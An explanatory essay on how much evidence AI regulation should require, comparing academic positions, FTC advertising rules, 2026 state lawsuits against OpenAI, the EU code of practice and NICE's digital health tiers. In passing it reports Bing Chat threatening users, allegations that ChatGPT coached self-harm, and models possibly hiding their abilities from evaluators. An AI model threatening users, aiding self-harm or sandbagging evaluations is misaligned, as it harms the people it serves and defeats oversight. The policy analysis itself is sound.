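In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. He said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

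The threshold formula partly supports Bommasani and co-authors. A committal policy, such as a ban on a type of model, is expensive and hard to undo, so C is large and p must be higher to justify it. But a large H lowers the threshold, and a fixed requirement for strong evidence doesn't adjust for that.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is biased, so a policy that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, but models trained not to make them still show subtler prejudices in the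 words they associate with that group.

Evidence about unprecedented failures arrives late. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Engineers had warned of the danger, but the shuttle's good record made their warnings easier to dismiss. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, by the method behind the rule of three.

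Industries have also used demands for better evidence to put off regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues quote this alongside recent statements about AI and ask readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

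The comparison shows that people can abuse an argument, not that the argument is wrong. The dangers from tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change all turned out to be real. A fair test would also include false alarms. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label and further research. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats didn't carry over to people, and Congress repealed the label requirement in 2000.

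Congress's compromise on saccharin illustrates a distinction central to Casper and colleagues' case. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient does, while process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to label, document or report. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that poor understanding of AI's risks is a reason to adopt process rules that make developers record and report those risks.

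They list 15 such goals, including registration of the most advanced models, third-party risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the UK had adopted one as of February 2025: a government institute to study AI. They argue that companies otherwise have a reason not to record dangers. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help the other side in court.

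Casper and colleagues probably underrate the burden of reporting requirements. They call the risk of making some companies do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the dangers of AI, but paperwork burdens small firms more than large ones. A required report is also still a developer's account of its own product, so the requirement will produce much better evidence if outsiders can check the report.

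### Where the two sides agree

In their July 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and co-authors cite Casper and colleagues and acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty. They write that policymakers shouldn't remain idle while evidence is scarce. The article calls on governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Most of this is process regulation, and much of it overlaps with the list of 15 goals.

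The article doesn't repeat the 2024 sentence about a high evidentiary standard. It instead suggests "if-then" protocols, in which policymakers agree in advance how to respond if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether models will soon help novices make biological weapons could still agree on what to do if a trial showed that models provided such help.

Casper and colleagues defend using a model's cost, or the computing power used to develop it, to decide which developers must report. Bommasani and co-authors warn against relying entirely on such measures because they are poor guides to risk. They also want research to focus on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to existing technology, while Casper and colleagues point out that any forecast of marginal risk is partly speculation.

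California has since moved towards the common ground. In September 2025 Governor Newsom, who had rejected the earlier bill for lack of evidence, signed SB 53. The law deals almost entirely with process, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Casper and colleagues also accuse the 2024 article of hiding its authors' interests. Five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies: Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had cofounded companies such as World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name the affiliations.

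In the *Science* article, eight of the 20 authors report ties to technology companies. They include Li, Stoica and Liang, as well as people whom Casper and colleagues had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora, a part-time employee of Meta, and Yejin Choi, a consultant to the chipmaker Nvidia. The statement does not list Pineau, who had left Meta that spring, or Varoquaux, a cofounder of the software company :probabl., but it adds that several authors hold further affiliations.

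The charge against the 2024 article was fair, but the later statement answers most of it. Companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for mandatory disclosure and legal protection for outside testers, so the authors' interests don't explain those recommendations. But those interests could have affected how much evidence the authors wanted before supporting stricter rules, and readers can now take that into account.

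### The burden of proof

When certainty is low, the outcome often depends on who has to prove the case. The trial of 153 novices in a biology laboratory provides very low certainty that current AI models make little or no difference to what such people can do. If a developer has to show that its model adds little risk before releasing it, the trial isn't enough, and the release is blocked. The release can go ahead if a government instead has to show that the model adds substantial risk before restricting it, because the trial isn't enough to show that either.

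American drug law has shifted more of the burden of proof onto companies. Under a 1938 act, a company submitted evidence that a new drug was safe and could generally start selling it unless the government objected within a set period. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for approval and provide substantial evidence that the drug works. As a result, patients get fewer useless drugs but wait longer for some good ones.

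It makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily produce the evidence, and for an unreleased model that is nearly always the developer. No one can prove that a harm will never happen, so a workable rule has to set a level of risk and require the developer to show that the model falls below it. Safety cases are one format for showing this.

### Advertising claims in the United States

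The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Its 1984 policy statement on substantiation lists the factors that determine how much evidence is reasonable: the type of claim and product, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. This is close to a threshold rule, because the required evidence rises with the damage a false claim could do. An advertiser that claims a particular level of support, for example by saying "tests prove", must have at least that much.

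The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, and Workado had trained it only on academic writing while telling customers that it had used a wider range of material. GRADE reviewers would call this indirectness, since accuracy on academic writing is weak evidence of accuracy on blog posts. In August 2025, the FTC finalized an order that bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify customers of the settlement.

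In court, an advertiser has to show what evidence it relied on, and the FTC then has to prove the evidence was inadequate. An advertiser with no evidence is therefore in breach even if its claim later turns out to be true.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the suits mainly allege that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing.

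The states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

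The choice of law affects what the states have to prove. A Platformer article, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), explains that the states' lawsuits are not mainly product liability cases and may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. It predicts that OpenAI will argue, among other things, that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. That would be a serious answer to a claim that ChatGPT caused a death, but a weaker one to a claim of deception, which concerns what OpenAI knew and what it told the public.

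Because "safe" is vague, a court has to decide what an ordinary parent would take it to mean, and that is unlikely to be a failure rate on a benchmark.

Some of the remedies Arkansas seeks in its lawsuit against OpenAI would shift the burden of proof to the company once the state had proved its case. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that, besides $10,000 for each violation, Arkansas is seeking a halt to tests of the company's most advanced models, which would last until independent monitors had verified the safeguards. The state is also seeking a ban on self-improving AI, which would end only if OpenAI demonstrated that such systems would respect human values. Nobody has an agreed test for that, so the ban could be permanent.

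Other states have brought similar cases. Florida had sued in June, in what its attorney general called the first suit of its kind by a state, and California sued in November over the safety of OpenAI's testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. If courts accept that theory, a developer's statements in a system card about how it contains its models could carry the same legal risk as advertising claims.

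### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance by other means.

The code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity is close to a low risk of bias, and external validity is close to directness. Evaluators must also try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, even when the model might be hiding them. Signatories must use independent external evaluators unless they can't find anyone qualified or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

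The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a developer to set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets them. The developer reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. It therefore bears the burden of proof, but it also chooses the threshold. The code has no counterpart to GRADE's four levels of certainty, so two companies could both report "rigorous" evaluations that rest on very different amounts of evidence.

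### NICE's tiers for digital health

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has a framework for the evidence that digital health products should have before the health service buys them. NICE revised it in 2022 to cover AI more fully. The framework sorts products by what they do:

- Tier A products help run services and have no direct effect on patients' health, such as software for staff rotas.
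- Tier B products help people communicate, record symptoms or live more healthily.
- Tier C products inform or direct clinical care, diagnose conditions or treat them.

Companies in every tier should show that the benefits they claim can be achieved in practice. Tier C companies also have to show effectiveness in studies suited to the claim, such as an accuracy study for a diagnostic tool. The company and the buyer should agree on how to track performance over time. The framework is guidance, so a product that falls short is still legal, but a buyer has a good reason to refuse it.

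The four arrangements place the burden differently:

| Arrangement | Who has to show what | When |
|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation rule | The advertiser must have a reasonable basis for its claim. The FTC must prove that the basis was inadequate. | Before the claim appears |
| State suits | The state must prove that OpenAI's statements or practices were unfair or deceptive. | After release |
| EU code of practice | The developer must show the AI Office that systemic risks are acceptable by criteria it has set. | Before release, with later updates |
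| NICE framework | The company must show the buyer that the product delivers its claimed benefits, with more evidence for riskier uses. | Before purchase, and during use |

A product can fall outside all of these standards. Suppose a company sells a general chatbot that many anxious teenagers use for support. If the company advertises it as "proven to reduce anxiety", the FTC can demand the proof, and in England the chatbot would belong in Tier C of NICE's framework. If the company calls it a friendly companion and makes no health claims, the company has little to substantiate and NICE's framework may not apply. The EU code concentrates on large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it might not require a study of those teenagers either. A state could still sue over harm to them, but it would have to find the evidence itself.
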